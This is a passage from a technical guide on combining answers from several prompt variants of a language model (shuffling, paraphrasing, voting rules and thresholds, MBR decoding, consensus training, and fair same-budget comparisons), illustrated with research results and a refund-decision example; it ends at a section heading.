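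The order of the items in the prompt matters more when the task is to rank a list. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed *permutation self-consistency*, which has the model rank several shuffled copies of the list and returns the central ranking, the one with the smallest total distance to all the outputs. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. If three shuffles produce A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B, the central ranking is A-B-C, because it differs from each of the others by one pair, for a total of 2, and every other ranking has a total of at least 3.

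Taking the consensus over 20 shuffles of the list raised GPT-4's score for sorting arithmetic expressions by value from 83.5 to 89.6, where 100 is the correct order. The score of Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, rose from 34.7 to 52.9. Raising the temperature, the usual way to vary answers in self-consistency, made little difference. In a test on search results, GPT-4 gained about 5%, while a model already trained on shuffled lists gained only 0.4%.

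Those models are old, but shuffling has also helped newer ones. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. Combining the picks from seven orders of the answers raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.33% to 89.67%. Each final score combined three runs of the seven orders, or 21 calls per question. The method corrected 21 of GPT-5.4's picks and spoiled 5. For Claude it corrected 17 and spoiled 7, which is weaker evidence. Repeating the original order as many times gave no stable gain, so the reordering itself probably caused the improvement.

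List order has almost no effect on some models. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compares search results listed in their original order with the same results in random order. Shuffling changed the score of Gemini Decision 1 by at most 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on each of three datasets, so asking it again with the list reordered would correct very little. Shuffling lowered the score of Perplexity Flash v1.2 by 0.026 on biology questions and raised it by 0.037 on programming questions. An alternative is to ask a separate yes/no question about each item, so that there is no list order to vary.

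### Checking that a view still asks the same question

Shuffling a list rarely changes what a question means, unless the question mentions "the second option" or the order matters, as in a recipe. Paraphrasing can easily change the meaning. Suppose the shop asks a model, "Did the customer ask to return the kettle within 30 days of receiving it?" and a paraphrase reads, "Did the customer request a return no more than 30 days after buying the kettle?" The paraphrase counts the 30 days from purchase instead of receipt.

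The two questions sound alike, but one counts from delivery and the other from purchase. If the customer bought the kettle on March 1, received it on March 8 and asked to return it on April 4, the first answer is yes (27 days) and the second is no (34 days). The model can answer both correctly and still appear unstable. If two of three views count from purchase, the consensus will be no, which is wrong even though the model made no mistake. Most returns come well inside or well outside both limits, so the wording error might go unnoticed for months.

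One safeguard is to have a model compare each paraphrase with the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) has the model check whether the two could replace each other in the same context, whether the paraphrase adds or removes constraints, and whether both make the same assumptions. These checks are better than asking whether the two mean roughly the same thing, because a paraphrase can keep the gist but change a constraint, as the kettle paraphrase does. The instructions for writing paraphrases also help. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers nearly 54,000 test questions, tells the model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, which are easy to get wrong.

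Studies differ on how reliable these automatic checks are. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people split 1,072 pairs of reworded questions among themselves and judged whether each pair asked "the exact same thing". Their judgments matched the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that 78 of 240 reworded instructions for a robot (32%) changed the task. All 240 had passed both a model's check and a threshold for embedding similarity, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

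Part of the gap probably comes from the material. Rewording is less likely to change the meaning of a school mathematics problem than that of an instruction that has to identify one particular bowl on a table. The robot study also used a strict test, in which a paraphrase passed only if a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. A single author who knew the study's hypotheses did the judging, so the 32% may be too high. Even so, the result is a good reason for a person to read every paraphrase before using it thousands of times, especially when there are only five.

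A high similarity score is weak evidence on its own that two prompts ask the same question, because replacing "receiving" with "buying" can change the meaning while barely changing the text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), versions of a grading prompt had an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but when three people rated whether the versions set the same task, the average was 76 out of 100.

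Another check is to run each view alone on cases with known answers. Suppose the original prompt gets 80 of 100 cases right and a paraphrase gets 70. Only the cases where exactly one of them is right help compare the two, say 14 for the original and 4 for the paraphrase. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the paraphrase is probably worse. Reading the 14 cases shows whether the paraphrase changes the question or is just a worse prompt, and either is a reason to replace it. The set should include borderline cases, because the kettle paraphrase could pass this check if none of the 100 cases fell between the two deadlines.

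### How many views to use

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few views. Tang and colleagues got 67% of the improvement from twenty shuffles with just five, and the gains from adding more fell sharply after five to ten. GPT-5.4 got most of its gain from reordering with three orders. More views can also hurt if the additional ones are worse. Gou and colleagues found that performance peaked between 7 and 15 orders and then declined slightly. Hellwig and colleagues likewise found that voting over every order was worse than voting over some of them.

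Near-identical views take as much compute as different ones but add little. Five views whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent votes under the formula for the effective number of votes, while five with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1. Changing "Is this message about" to "Does this message concern" would probably produce views with highly correlated errors.

The reason is easiest to see when the answer is a number. Li, Tan and colleagues treat the answer from view $k$ as the truth, plus a bias $b_k$ that comes from the prompt, plus a chance error $\varepsilon_k$. If the chance errors are independent and average zero, the mean of $K$ answers has an expected squared error of

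$$\bar b^{\,2} + \frac{\bar v}{K}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average bias of the views and $\bar v$ is the average variance of their chance errors. Repeating one prompt shrinks the chance term but leaves the prompt's bias unchanged, and using near-identical views has almost the same effect. Biases of +4, −2 and +1 average only +1. But if three prompts have biases of +1, +6 and +8, the average is +5, and the first prompt alone would have been better.

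Their robot experiment is an extreme case of this. The model, OpenVLA, had learned each task from a single wording of the instruction. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with that wording and 47.6% with one paraphrase. A consensus over the original and three paraphrases reached 68.8%, better than one paraphrase but much worse than the original alone. Chat models have seen questions in many wordings, so a question and its paraphrases should usually be closer in quality. A prompt that someone has tuned for months may be more like the robot's instruction, because quick rewordings of it are likely to be worse.

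To test whether a new view adds anything, you can run the original prompt twice on a sample of cases and the new view once. If the two original runs give different answers on 6% of cases, and the new view differs from the original on 7%, the new view is hardly different from another run. If it differs on 20% and is about as accurate as the original, it is worth adding.

Two views are not enough to tell how sensitive a question is to order in general. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had two small models rank lists of 20 films or videos, presenting each list in eight different orders. The disagreement between the first two rankings of a list barely predicted the disagreement among four new ones (correlations between −0.06 and 0.28). The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four rankings included the original two, largely because the same outputs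 then counted toward both measures of disagreement.

The number of views can vary by question. Hellwig and colleagues also tried running all the orders only for the 25% of reviews on which the model was least confident in its first answer, and a single order for the rest. This beat using a single order for every review in all but one setting, though using all the orders for every review usually did better still. For four-part tuples, the selective version needs about 7 calls per review on average instead of 24.

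## Combining the answers into one

Once every view has produced an answer, a program has to combine the answers into one. Most rules for doing this take a few lines of code, but small choices in those lines can change which answer wins.

### Making equivalent answers count as one

Suppose a model answers five versions of an arithmetic question with "0.5", "1/2", "50%", "0.25" and "0.25". A program that compares the raw text counts one vote for each of the first three answers and two for 0.25, so 0.25 wins. If the program first converts every answer to a number, a step called normalization, 0.5 wins by three votes to two.

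Matching answers takes little work when they are labels from a fixed list. The program ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization, and turns option letters back into labels. Formulas are harder because two can be equal but look different, such as $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}/2$. Many systems use SymPy, a program that does algebra, to decide whether two formulas match. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), a weighted vote on competition mathematics lost 2.0 points of accuracy when SymPy was replaced by a text-similarity score that was right about 89% of the time. When a coin flip decided which answers matched, the vote lost 7.5 points and did about as well as an average single answer. Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models on its public ranking of open models because its old method of checking math answers was broken, as described in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard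 with Math-Verify* (2025).

A program can also merge answers that differ. "1.500" means fifteen hundred to a German reader and one and a half to an American, so a program that ignores the convention can group two different numbers together. With a tolerance of 0.5, 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 doesn't match 10.8, so the groups depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Rounding every answer to a whole number first gives stable groups, although it separates 10.49 from 10.51.

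### Unreadable answers and ties

Sometimes the program can't find an answer in a reply, because the model ran out of space, refused, or put the answer somewhere unexpected. A more flexible program recovers many of these answers. In *Which Answers Agree?*, a study of votes over stored outputs, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) found that accepting only answers the model put in a box, a common convention in mathematics, made 36.5% of outputs unusable and cut accuracy from 54.92% to 37.36%.

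The remaining unreadable replies should count as abstentions. Suppose nine calls return the right answer three times, the same wrong answer twice, and an unreadable reply four times. If the unreadable replies count as abstentions, the right answer wins by three votes to two. If the program stores each one as an empty answer and counts it as a vote, the empty answer wins with four. Gui and colleagues found that counting unreadable outputs as one shared wrong answer changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points. When one view produces unreadable replies far more often than the others, its template probably needs fixing.

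It is also useful to store the answers themselves, not just whether each was right. If 8 of 20 stored answers are right, a vote over 9 drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong answers are identical and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. A log of only right and wrong would be the same in both cases. Stored answers also let a builder compare five votes with nine by voting over subsets, without any new calls.

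Ties are common when there are few votes. Standard self-consistency returns whichever tied answer came first, while Gui and colleagues pick one at random. When the votes are samples from one prompt, the choice makes no difference on average, because the order of the samples is itself random. When the votes come from different views, taking the earliest answer favors the first view, which is sensible if the builder has put the best prompt first. Picking at random can give different answers from the same votes, which is odd in a system meant to make answers stable.

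### How many votes to require

A stricter rule than plurality voting returns the leading answer only if it has a majority, or at least some chosen number of votes, and otherwise gives no answer. Suppose each of five independent calls gives the right answer with probability 0.5, the same tempting wrong answer with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer that no other call gives with probability 0.2.

| Votes needed | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share of given answers that are right |
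|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (no answer on a tie) | 17% | 61% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 34% | 50% | 16% | 75% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 86% |
| 5 of 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 93% |

Requiring a majority instead of a plurality does more harm than good here, since it removes 11 percentage points of right answers and only 6 of wrong ones. A stricter threshold makes the given answers much more reliable but leaves most questions unanswered. When the tempting wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a stricter threshold makes the given answers less reliable. If the two probabilities are swapped, the share of given answers that are right falls from 27% under plurality to 7% under unanimity.

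In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) proved that raising the voting threshold can never increase the number of right answers, and measured how it affects the reliability of the answers that remain. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, repeatedly extract three findings from 500 heart-surgery reports. For the severity of a leaking mitral valve, a single call was right 70% of the time and the plurality answer 74%. Under the strictest thresholds, 93% of the answers given were right. On multiplication problems that a larger Llama model had to answer without showing its work, the same change raised the figure from 61% to 88%. These models made many scattered errors, which are the errors a threshold filters out best.

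With some labeled cases, a builder can measure how often an answer with a given number of votes is right. On grade-school math problems in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), answers with one of four votes were right 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three 77.8%. On those problems, three votes out of four would not be enough for a builder who wants at most one wrong answer in ten.

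Requiring more yes answers before approving something reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. Suppose the shop asks the model in five independent ways whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Each answer is yes with probability 0.8 if the customer qualifies and 0.3 if not.

| Yes votes needed | Unqualified customers approved | Qualified customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.03% |
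| 2 | 47% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 67% |

The best number of votes to require for a refund depends on what each mistake costs and what share of customers qualify. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers qualify, a wrong refund costs $40 and a wrong refusal costs $10. Requiring three votes then costs about $1,170 in mistakes, compared with $1,950 for two votes and $2,490 for four. If a wrong refusal costs only $1, because the customer can easily ask for a second look, requiring four votes is cheapest, at about $360.

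With an even number of votes, the tie rule determines the threshold, even if nobody chose that threshold deliberately. Four of the same views split two to two fairly often. If a tie means approval, the shop approves 35% of unqualified customers and refuses 3% of qualified ones. If a tie means refusal, it approves 8% of unqualified customers and refuses 18% of qualified ones.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports the same tradeoff between precision and recall in identifying members of the public among speakers at city council meetings. The most precise rule required two classifiers to agree, and 93.0% of the speakers it labeled as public were members of the public. Accepting a yes from either of two classifiers found the most public speakers, at 85.4%. A majority vote gave the best balance, with an F1 score of 83.2.

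Close votes are worth checking whatever the threshold. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines panels of models that judge whether code is correct. When a single vote could decide the verdict, the panels rejected 33.7% of correct programs, compared with 7.5% otherwise, and accepted 53.6% of faulty ones, compared with 39.1%. Having a person review close votes would catch many wrong rejections but miss the large share of faulty programs that passed by a wider margin. Giving more weight to the model's more confident votes doesn't seem to help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that it never beat a plain vote in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

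### Pooling samples or voting on winners

A builder who samples each view several times can either pool all the samples into one vote or take each view's most common answer and vote among those. The two rules can give opposite results, as in the earlier example with three prompts, because only pooling reflects how far each view's top answer leads.

The table shows how both rules perform as the number of samples grows, for three prompts that answer a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45.

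| Samples per prompt | Pooled vote right | Vote among the prompts' winners right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 25 | 99% | 52% |
| 1,001 | almost always | almost never |

Pooling is not always better. If the prompts are right with probability 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55, every figure in the table becomes the chance of a wrong answer, and the vote among winners succeeds instead. A view can lean heavily toward one answer because its wording makes the question clear or because it changes the question, like the paraphrase that counted 30 days from purchase instead of delivery. Pooling suits views that someone has checked carefully, while voting on winners limits the damage from one bad paraphrase. A builder who can't decide should look at the cases where the two rules disagree.

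### Averaging the prompts as the model writes

A program can combine the prompts' predictions at every token instead of letting each prompt produce a whole answer, as Guo, Wei and colleagues (2025) do in *M-Ped*.

1. Write $n$ prompts that mean the same thing and attach the input to each.
2. Run the model on all of them in one batch to get $n$ sets of probabilities for the next token.
3. Average the sets and pick one token from the average.
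4. Add that token to the end of all $n$ texts and go back to step 2 until the output is complete.

If $P_i$ is prompt $i$, $x$ the input and $y_{<j}$ the output so far, the probability of the next token $y_j$ is

$$p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, P_i)$$

The prompts have different lengths, so the software puts filler tokens in front of the shorter ones. Filler at the end would separate the prompt from its continuation.

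For a one-token label, picking the label with the highest average probability across prompts gives the same winner as pooling a very large number of samples. For longer texts the result can differ, because every prompt has to continue from the same words. The method also returns a single text with no vote count, so users can't tell from the output when the prompts would have disagreed.

The gains were modest. Combining two prompts gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 18.88 for translating talks from English to Chinese on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompts alone scored 17.37 and 17.23. On short programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.1% at the first attempt with combined prompts, compared with 32.1% for the better prompt alone. Three prompts were not meaningfully better than two, and four were slightly worse. The advantage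 nearly disappeared with beam search, a decoding method that tracks several partial texts at once.

Guo and colleagues also sampled 50 simplified versions of each sentence and selected the best by an automatic score. Two prompts then beat the first prompt alone by only 0.7 points, down from 2.1, so ordinary resampling provides some of the same benefit. The method for combining prompts requires control over how the model picks its tokens. Companies such as OpenAI don't give outside users that control, so in practice the method is limited to open models.

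### Choosing among free texts

Two summaries or translations are almost never identical, so counting matching answers fails. *Minimum Bayes risk* decoding, an old idea from statistics, returns the candidate that is most similar on average to the others. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the candidates and $u$ is a measure of similarity, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

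Suppose three views draft a reply about the kettle:

- A: "The refund arrives within five days."
- B: "The refund arrives within five working days."
- C: "The refund arrives next month."

A simple measure of similarity between two replies is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Replies A and B share 6 of 7 words (0.86), A and C share 3 of 8 (0.38), and B and C share 3 of 9 (0.33).

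| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 and 0.38 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.86 and 0.33 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.35 |

The method returns A. It rejected the outlier, but it chose between A and B by counting words. A customer might care whether the shop means working days. The result can only be as good as the similarity measure. If $u$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, each answer's average is its share of the other votes, and the method becomes self-consistency.

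*Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024) compares drawing candidates from many prompts with drawing them from one. Both methods used the same number of candidates, which makes the comparison fairer than most. With 20 candidate programs per problem, the open model CodeLlama 70B solved 68.9% of a set of programming problems using many prompts, compared with 61.6% using one. GPT-4 went from 81.7% to 82.9%. Two programs counted as similar if they produced the same outputs on the example inputs in the problem.

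Much of the gain from varying the prompts depended on choosing ones that had tested well. On a text simplification task with 100 candidates, a single prompt scored 74.67 on an automatic quality measure, and prompts drawn at random from the collection scored 74.91. Drawing more often from the prompts that had done best on held-out examples raised the score to 79.08. With only ten candidates, random prompts did worse than a single prompt on both simplification and code.

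The simplification experiment selected and graded texts with the same measure, which favors any method that produces more varied candidates. Heineman and colleagues found improvements on most of the other measures they checked. The method is also slow, because it compares every candidate with every other. Simplifying one sentence took about 2 seconds with ordinary decoding and about 3 minutes with 100 candidates.

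Choosing one candidate discards anything useful in the others. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) instead build a new text from the parts that several samples share. Their program lines up five answers word by word, and a second model identifies which of the differing passages mean the same thing. The program keeps passages that appear in at least a chosen share of the answers, and the second model repairs the grammar. In short biographies, the share of facts supported by a reference text was up to 31% higher than in an average answer. As with voting, a higher threshold removes more invented facts, but it also removes true facts that only one or two samples mention.

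### Letting a model read the candidates

A simpler way to handle free text is to put all the candidates into one prompt and ask a model to pick the most consistent one. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, *universal self-consistency*, in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. With eight samples per question, it nearly matched counting votes on math problems (90.2% against 90.4% on grade-school problems with Google's PaLM 2) and needed no program to extract the answers. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. Accuracy on the grade-school problems fell when the number of samples rose to 16, possibly because models of that time were poor at counting across a long prompt.

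Newer results are similarly close. *Verification Beats Voting* makes three comparisons between taking a vote over four samples and using one extra call to choose among them. The extra call raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.3% and from 56.4% to 56.8%, and lowered it from 24.0% to 22.0%. When a program can compare the answers, counting them takes one fewer call and is about as accurate.

A model can also read the candidate answers and write its own. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested how much of the benefit comes from having several different candidates. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 200 factual questions under four conditions: no candidates, one candidate and two empty slots, one candidate copied into all three slots, and three candidates from different models. Kim ran the test with a weaker and a stronger set of models supplying the candidates.

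| What the reading model received | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same candidate three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the weaker candidates, the model scored 2.7 points higher when given three separate answers than when given three copies of one answer, but it would have done better with no candidates at all. With the stronger candidates, three separate answers raised the score by 15.5 points over no candidates. A single candidate accounts for 8.8 of those points, and the other two add 6.7. Reporting only the comparison with copies would exaggerate the value of variety for the weaker candidates and understate it for the stronger ones.

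Copying a candidate adds no information, yet it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in one case and raised it by 3.3 in the other. In an exploratory breakdown, copying wrong answers from the weaker set lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, and copying right answers from the stronger set raised it by 5.8. The reading model apparently treats repetition as evidence. This is a concern for multi-view prompting because several views of one model can easily repeat the same mistake.

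When the candidates were three samples from a single model, reading them was no more accurate than answering directly. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the same kind of question, which could be chance, and by 6.0 points on a second set. Candidates can also leave out information from the documents they are based on. The reading model was right 65.6% of the time when given the documents, 47.2% when given only answers that another model had drawn from them, and 65.7% when given both. On the second set, the corresponding figures were 91.0%, 74.7% and 80.7%. The reading model should therefore see the original material, and the builder should check that adding the candidates doesn't lower its accuracy.

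### Training on the consensus

All these rules require several calls for each question. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the consensus to train the model, so that afterwards a single prompt gives the answer most prompts would have given. For each training question, they run every template and take the model's most likely label under each. If no label has a strict majority, they skip the question. Otherwise they train the model to give the majority label under every template. A second training term pulls the model's predictions under templates that gave a different label or were less confident toward its predictions under the most confident templates in the majority. The training uses no correct answers, though they used some to choose among versions of the trained model.

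In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each, this training raised the rate at which two templates agreed by 11.6 points on average and the F1 score by 8.9 points. On the first part of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, F1 rose from 39 to 58. Results also improved on templates left out of training, so the model had learned more than a fixed list of wordings.

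The training targets were often wrong. Before training, a strict majority existed for 93.9% of the validation questions, but those majority labels had an F1 score of only 59.5. On three datasets where the model was initially weak, agreement rose but performance didn't improve. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

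If three of five templates share a mistake, training on the majority labels leads the model to make it on the other two as well. A split vote, which someone might have checked, becomes a unanimous wrong answer. A builder can reduce the risk by scoring the majority labels on a few hundred questions with known answers before training, and leaving out any task where they score badly. Hejabi and colleagues measured the accuracy of their majority labels, and the three datasets where training didn't help were the ones where the labels had scored worst.

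## Whether varied prompts do better than repeating one prompt

A consensus of nine answers can come from nine different prompts or from running the best available prompt nine times. Many papers don't compare these two options. They compare varied prompts with a single call to the model, which makes almost any voting method look effective. Five independent votes can raise accuracy from 70% to 84%, whether they come from five prompts or from one.

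The *same-budget baseline* samples one good prompt as many times as the multi-view method calls the model, then also takes a vote over the answers. For a fair comparison, the repeated prompt should be chosen using questions outside the test set and sampled at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ. The multi-view method's call count should include any calls used to write the paraphrases.

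### Paraphrases of the question

An early experiment gave the repeated prompt more calls than the varied ones. In *Self-Para-Consistency* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote two paraphrases of a question in one call, then used three more to answer the original and both paraphrases with greedy decoding. It wrote a short Python program for each answer, and the most common result became the final answer. The paper compared this method with self-consistency, which repeats the same prompt, using five or ten samples. Its table shows the best self-consistency result over three temperatures.

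| Test | One greedy answer | Self-consistency, 5 samples | Self-consistency, 10 samples | Original and two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.8 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 82.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| ASDiv (simpler word problems) | 85.8 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with huge numbers) | 56.8 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| Dates | 77.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 79.0 |

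The paraphrases beat five samples on every test and ten samples on four of the five, though only the gain on GSM-Hard is large. However, the paraphrased prompts may have been better prompts. The instructions asked for rewordings that made the question clearer, and each paraphrase appeared next to the original question because GPT-3.5 sometimes dropped a fact when it reworded a problem. Two of the three votes therefore came from a prompt that stated the question twice. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate that prompt was on its own or when sampled ten times. If the clearer wording caused the gain, repeating that prompt would have been the best use of the calls.

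### Reworded instructions for automated judges

Developers often have one language model score the output of another, a setup called an automated judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. The experiment covered 12 datasets and five judge models, each with an original prompt and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to zero. Agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa,

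$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two scores of the same item match and $P_e$ is how often they would match by chance. If yes/no verdicts match 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6.

Five runs of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. For agreement across reworded prompts, the paper's text gives a kappa of 0.24, but the values in its table of results by model and task average 0.40. Ten people who scored texts under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so even by the higher figure, the wording affected the models much more than it affected people. The effect also depended on the task. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the models judged whether an answer followed from given evidence, and 0.26 when they rated the overall quality of a reply in a conversation.

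When the judges ran one fixed prompt at temperature 0.7, kappa was 0.39, so rewording the prompt at a temperature near zero changed the scores about as much as ordinary sampling does. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of items, but a user might get the same variety by sampling one prompt repeatedly.

The experiment then combined the five scores for each item and measured how well the result correlated with human scores on three datasets. The paper uses "plurality" for a score that more than half of the prompts gave, which is usually called a majority. The first row below is for the original prompt alone.

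| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Majority score, dropping items without one | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Majority score, or the average if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The winning rule drops every item on which no score has a majority. On tasks with more than two possible scores, it kept only 59% of items. The rule is probably graded on easier items, where the prompts agree because the right score is obvious, while the other rules are graded on all items. The last row is the fairer comparison because it covers every item, and there the majority rule beats plain averaging on one dataset and loses on two. Computing the original prompt's correlation on the retained items alone would directly test whether they are easier.

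Averaging does improve on the original prompt, but repetition could explain all of that. If each score has correlation $r$ with the human score, and any two scores for the same item have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ scores has correlation

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $r = 0.47$, as on Topical-Chat, and an assumed $c$ of 0.6, the formula gives 0.57 for the average of five scores, close to the 0.55 in the table. The formula applies equally to five prompts and to five samples of one prompt. The paper has no same-budget baseline and acknowledges that its gains may come partly from judging each item repeatedly.

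To avoid making five calls for every item, the paper also trains a small classifier on about 370,000 examples to predict, from the item and the instructions, whether the original prompt's score will match the majority. If it predicts a match, the system stops after one call. In tests, the classifier correctly predicted a match for 69% of the items where the scores matched, and correctly predicted a mismatch for 85% of the others. Items that need more scoring take about 4.25 calls on average, so the paper calculates the average per item as $0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 = 1.99$ calls, 60% fewer than five.

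That calculation assumes that the original prompt matches the majority on every item. On tasks with more than two scores, this is true of only 44% of items in the paper. The other 56% need $0.851 \times 4.25 + 0.149 \times 1 = 3.76$ calls on average, so the overall average is $0.44 \times 1.99 + 0.56 \times 3.76 = 2.98$ calls. This cuts the number of calls by about 40%, but 15% of the items that needed more scoring don't get it.

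### Judging proofs from several angles

The best evidence for varied prompts comes from Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. They gave models olympiad-level problems with proofs written by other models, and asked whether each proof was correct. Human graders had already marked the proofs, and on two of the three datasets only full marks counted as correct. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. They also measured repeatability, the share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs.

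Small open models did fairly well at checking proofs with standard prompts. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the small models were much less repeatable and accepted too many flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated a proof's bad step and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument and credited the proof with it.

Mistakes like these can depend on the prompt. Naik and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code search for prompts that would catch the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One of these prompts asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed a real repair, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps. At least one of the 12 resulting prompts caught the error in all but a few of the proofs, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. The comparison favors the set because it had 12 tries at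 each proof and the single prompt had only one. The prompts were also too strict to use alone, rejecting up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

A second search looked for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The result was 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. With one specialized prompt, the model looks for the first invalid step. With another, it checks whether the proof shows exactly what the problem asks, and with a third, whether the conditions of each theorem hold. Each call returns a verdict on the whole proof, so the verdicts can be counted as votes. The system accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

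The 12 calls raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and repeatability by up to 15.9 points compared with one run of the best standard prompt. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and its repeatability from 76.8% to 92.0%. That accuracy gain is 9.7 points, which is more than the paper's reported maximum of 9.1. The search for the combination used only GPT-OSS-120B, but the combination also worked on other models.

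Those gains come from comparing 12 calls with one, but the paper's appendix includes a baseline that repeats the best single prompt 12 times. The baseline's acceptance threshold was picked after seeing the results, which favors the baseline. On average over the three datasets, the varied prompts still had better accuracy and repeatability for both models tested, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Merging all 12 prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the standard prompt.

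Three things weaken the result. The appendix shows the comparison only as a plot. The varied prompts came from a search with 30 rounds of revision, and the paper doesn't report whether the repeated prompt was tuned similarly, so part of the gain may come from better prompts rather than from variety. The error rates reported for one dataset cover all 1,000 of its proofs, including the 200 used in the search, though this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain because the other datasets also improved.

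Repeatability can improve for a simple reason that has nothing to do with accuracy. If call $i$ accepts a given proof with probability $p_i$, and the average over $N$ independent calls is $\bar p$, the variance of the number of accepting votes is

$$N\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The second term is zero when all the calls use the same prompt, and it grows as the prompts differ. Suppose one prompt accepts a proof half of the time. With twelve calls and a threshold of 8 acceptances, the system accepts the proof about 19% of the time, and two complete runs give different verdicts 31% of the time. Now suppose the twelve calls use different prompts, six that accept the proof 95% of the time and six that accept it 5% of the time. The average is still one half, but the system accepts the proof only 2.5% of the time, and two runs differ only 5% of the time. If the proof is correct,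 the varied prompts give more repeatable verdicts but are wrong more often. The accuracy gain in the experiment is therefore more important than the gain in repeatability.

Extra compute can also go toward longer reasoning, which improved both measures for the small models. The 12 short calls still beat a single call with long reasoning, except on balanced accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Mixed strategies on olympiad problems

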